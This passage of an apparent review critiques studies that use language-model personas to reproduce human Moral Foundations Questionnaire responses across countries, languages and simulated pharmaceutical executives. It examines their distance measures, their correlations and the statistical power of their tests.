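Münker describes the distances, which should show where the answers moved, as mean absolute differences between human and model responses. Such differences cannot exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but seven of the 114 published values do. Either the measure is something else or some answers fell outside the scale. The published distances also leave out runs without a country, so they cannot show whether naming the country helped.

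### Swapping the targets

A model can move closer to Egyptians because it has learned something about Egypt, or because its scores have moved toward people in general. Swapping the targets separates the two. For personas A and B and the matching human groups a and b, the researcher calculates

specificity = [d(A, b) + d(B, a)] − [d(A, a) + d(B, b)]

where d is the distance between a persona's scores and a group's. The result is positive if the personas are closer to their own groups than to each other's. If both personas give identical answers, it is zero, however close those answers are to either group.

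In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with similarities instead of distances. They gave the MFQ-2 to ten Chinese and ten American models, in Chinese and in English, and told each model that it was from China, that it was from the USA, or neither. Before comparing the answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, they standardized each respondent's 36 ratings to remove differences in how high people and models rate everything. They measured the similarity between two respondents as the correlation between their ratings.

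Average similarity between a model and a person was .207. It rose by .014 when the prompt named the person's nationality instead of the other one, and by .017 when the language matched. Both effects are tiny, though statistically significant because the analysis covers a very large number of pairs. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and on this questionnaire the tendency was as strong in the Chinese models as in the American ones.

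The effect of .014 may be weak partly because of the human ratings themselves. The average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, apparently because Chinese participants differed so much from one another. Even a persona that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would therefore have seemed slightly closer to Americans. To judge the size of the effect, a researcher could calculate a ceiling by replacing the model's answers with each country's true average.

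### Estimating 48 countries

A model can also estimate a population's answers without playing a member of it. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that they compared these estimates with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's age and sex distribution. They ran similar tests with Llama models and Gemini Pro.

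The models overestimated care and underestimated purity. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. According to Dolan, the estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

These errors cannot come from poor role-play, since nobody asked the models to adopt a persona. If a model has wrong information about what Moroccans value, telling it to answer as a Moroccan is unlikely to help. However, the GPT versions that Dolan names (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer models may have better information.

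Another possible explanation for the finding about overall concern is that people in some countries may agree with statements more readily, which raises all their MFQ-2 scores. The models may have missed that habit rather than a difference in values. But the habit cannot explain why the models overestimated care while underestimating purity, which is an error in their relative levels. It also cannot explain the results of Haslett and colleagues, who removed each respondent's general level before comparing.

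Any such test has to compare the personas with human data. Greco and colleagues compared their personas' MFQ-2 scores with scores that a language model had assigned to each value of the ten cultural variables, such as "very proud" of one's nation. Although anthropologists reviewed the language model's scoring, agreement between the two sets would mainly show that language models make the same associations between culture and morality, and both sets could reflect the same stereotypes.

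### Changing the language instead

Prompting in another language differs from assigning a persona because the prompt doesn't describe a person. It also doesn't specify which population the model should resemble. For example, Spanish is the main language of five of Münker's 19 countries.

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, and the scores varied a good deal. Care, loyalty and purity scores were higher in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Haslett and colleagues point out that the purity result is the opposite of what we would expect if each language brought out its speakers' values, because the Western skew in models usually includes low purity ratings. In the 48-country study, the researchers also collected answers in local languages from 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in the same languages. Dolan reports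 that the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

### Virtual top managers

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues built personas of real people in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026). They collected interviews, news articles and annual reports for chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies, and used text-analysis software to score each executive's language on the five foundations. They then used OpenAI's Assistants API to make four versions of each of 25 executives, and gave every version the MFQ. The table shows how the MFQ scores correlated with the scores from the texts.

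| Persona built from | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | .18 | .20 | .39 | .08 | .15 |
| The executive's texts | −.31 | .24 | .35 | −.07 | −.10 |
| Demographics and foundation scores | .60 | .64 | .63 | .18 | .67 |
| Foundation scores and texts | .04 | .35 | .38 | −.23 | .58 |

The researchers chose the third version as the best. But its prompt contained the same scores they then compared it with, so the correlations measure how well the model follows numerical instructions. No executive took the questionnaire. If the software's scores are a poor measure of what the executives value, the personas built from texts alone might resemble the executives more closely.

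The researchers next made 181 personas of the chosen kind and asked them, in six dilemmas, how acceptable it would be to sacrifice one person to save several others. In an earlier survey, 307 people had answered a questionnaire and dilemmas of this kind, so the researchers could compare how foundation scores relate to judgments in the personas and in people.

Matching such relationships is harder than matching averages. Suppose people average 3.5 on care and 3 on the dilemmas. If every persona gives those two answers plus some random noise, the sample will match both averages, but the correlation will be zero. Answers near the middle do well on d² but don't help reproduce a correlation. To reproduce a negative one, personas with higher care scores must object more to the sacrifice. A sample can also match the relationship but miss the averages, so a study should report both.

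Each persona answered under two instructions, one to rely on a single foundation score at a time and the other to draw on all five. The table gives the correlation of each MFQ score with the average sacrifice rating. It also gives the human regression coefficients, which adjust for the other four scores.

| | People, correlation | Personas, one score at a time | Personas, all scores | People, coefficient | Personas, all scores, coefficient |
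|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.21 | −.01 | .00 | −.25 | −.03 |
| Fairness | −.09 | −.04 | .03 | .06 | .03 |
| Loyalty | .04 | −.01 | .03 | .21 | .05 |
| Authority | −.04 | .05 | .01 | .07 | −.04 |
| Purity | −.16 | −.07 | .01 | −.25 | −.01 |

The table supports a much weaker claim than Garzon-Vico and colleagues' conclusion that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning with less intensity. People who score higher on care or purity are less willing to accept the sacrifice, but the personas' scores predict almost nothing about their judgments. The human figures imply that the five scores explain about 9% of the variance. For the personas, R² ranged from .017 to .051 across five runs with one score at a time, and from .003 to .015 with all scores. In a sample of 181, five random predictors would give an R² of about .028 on average, and R² would have to reach about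 .06 to be significant.

The researchers also point out that most of the correlations did not differ significantly from the human ones. But the human correlations for fairness, loyalty and authority are all within .1 of zero, so personas with no relationship at all would pass this test. Only care and purity have a clear human correlation to match. With the instruction to use all scores, the correlation for care differed significantly from the human one (p = .026), and the correlation for purity came close to doing so (p = .073).

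They suggest that the weak effects reflect a "CEO flavor", since executives tend to reason about outcomes. That might explain why executives would accept more sacrifices on average, but not why their care scores would no longer predict which of them accept sacrifices. There are also no data from real executives to check the explanation against.

The correlations among the personas' own foundation scores partly match those among Norwegians. With all scores in use, loyalty and authority correlated at .62, close to the Norwegian .67. But purity correlated less with these other two binding foundations (.28 with loyalty and .22 with authority) than with care (.33) and fairness (.40). Among Norwegians, purity correlates with loyalty and authority at about .65. Some of this pattern may come from the text-analysis scores in the prompts rather than from the model.

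Two changes would make the test more informative. The researchers calculated a correlation for each of five runs and then averaged them, so random noise within each run weakened every correlation. Averaging each persona's ratings across the runs before calculating the correlation would remove much of that noise. The researchers could also choose a judgment that the MFQ predicts better in people, such as ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. MFQ scores explain 17% to 38% of the variance in people's ratings of those vignettes, so a failure to reproduce that relationship would be easier to detect.

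Testing whether a persona resembles a particular person requires that person's own answers to the questionnaire. Executives are hard to recruit, but researchers could test the method on people who are willing to take it. They would build a persona from each participant's writing or interviews, leave the questionnaire answers out of the prompt, and check whether the persona's scores are closer to that participant's scores than to the other participants'.
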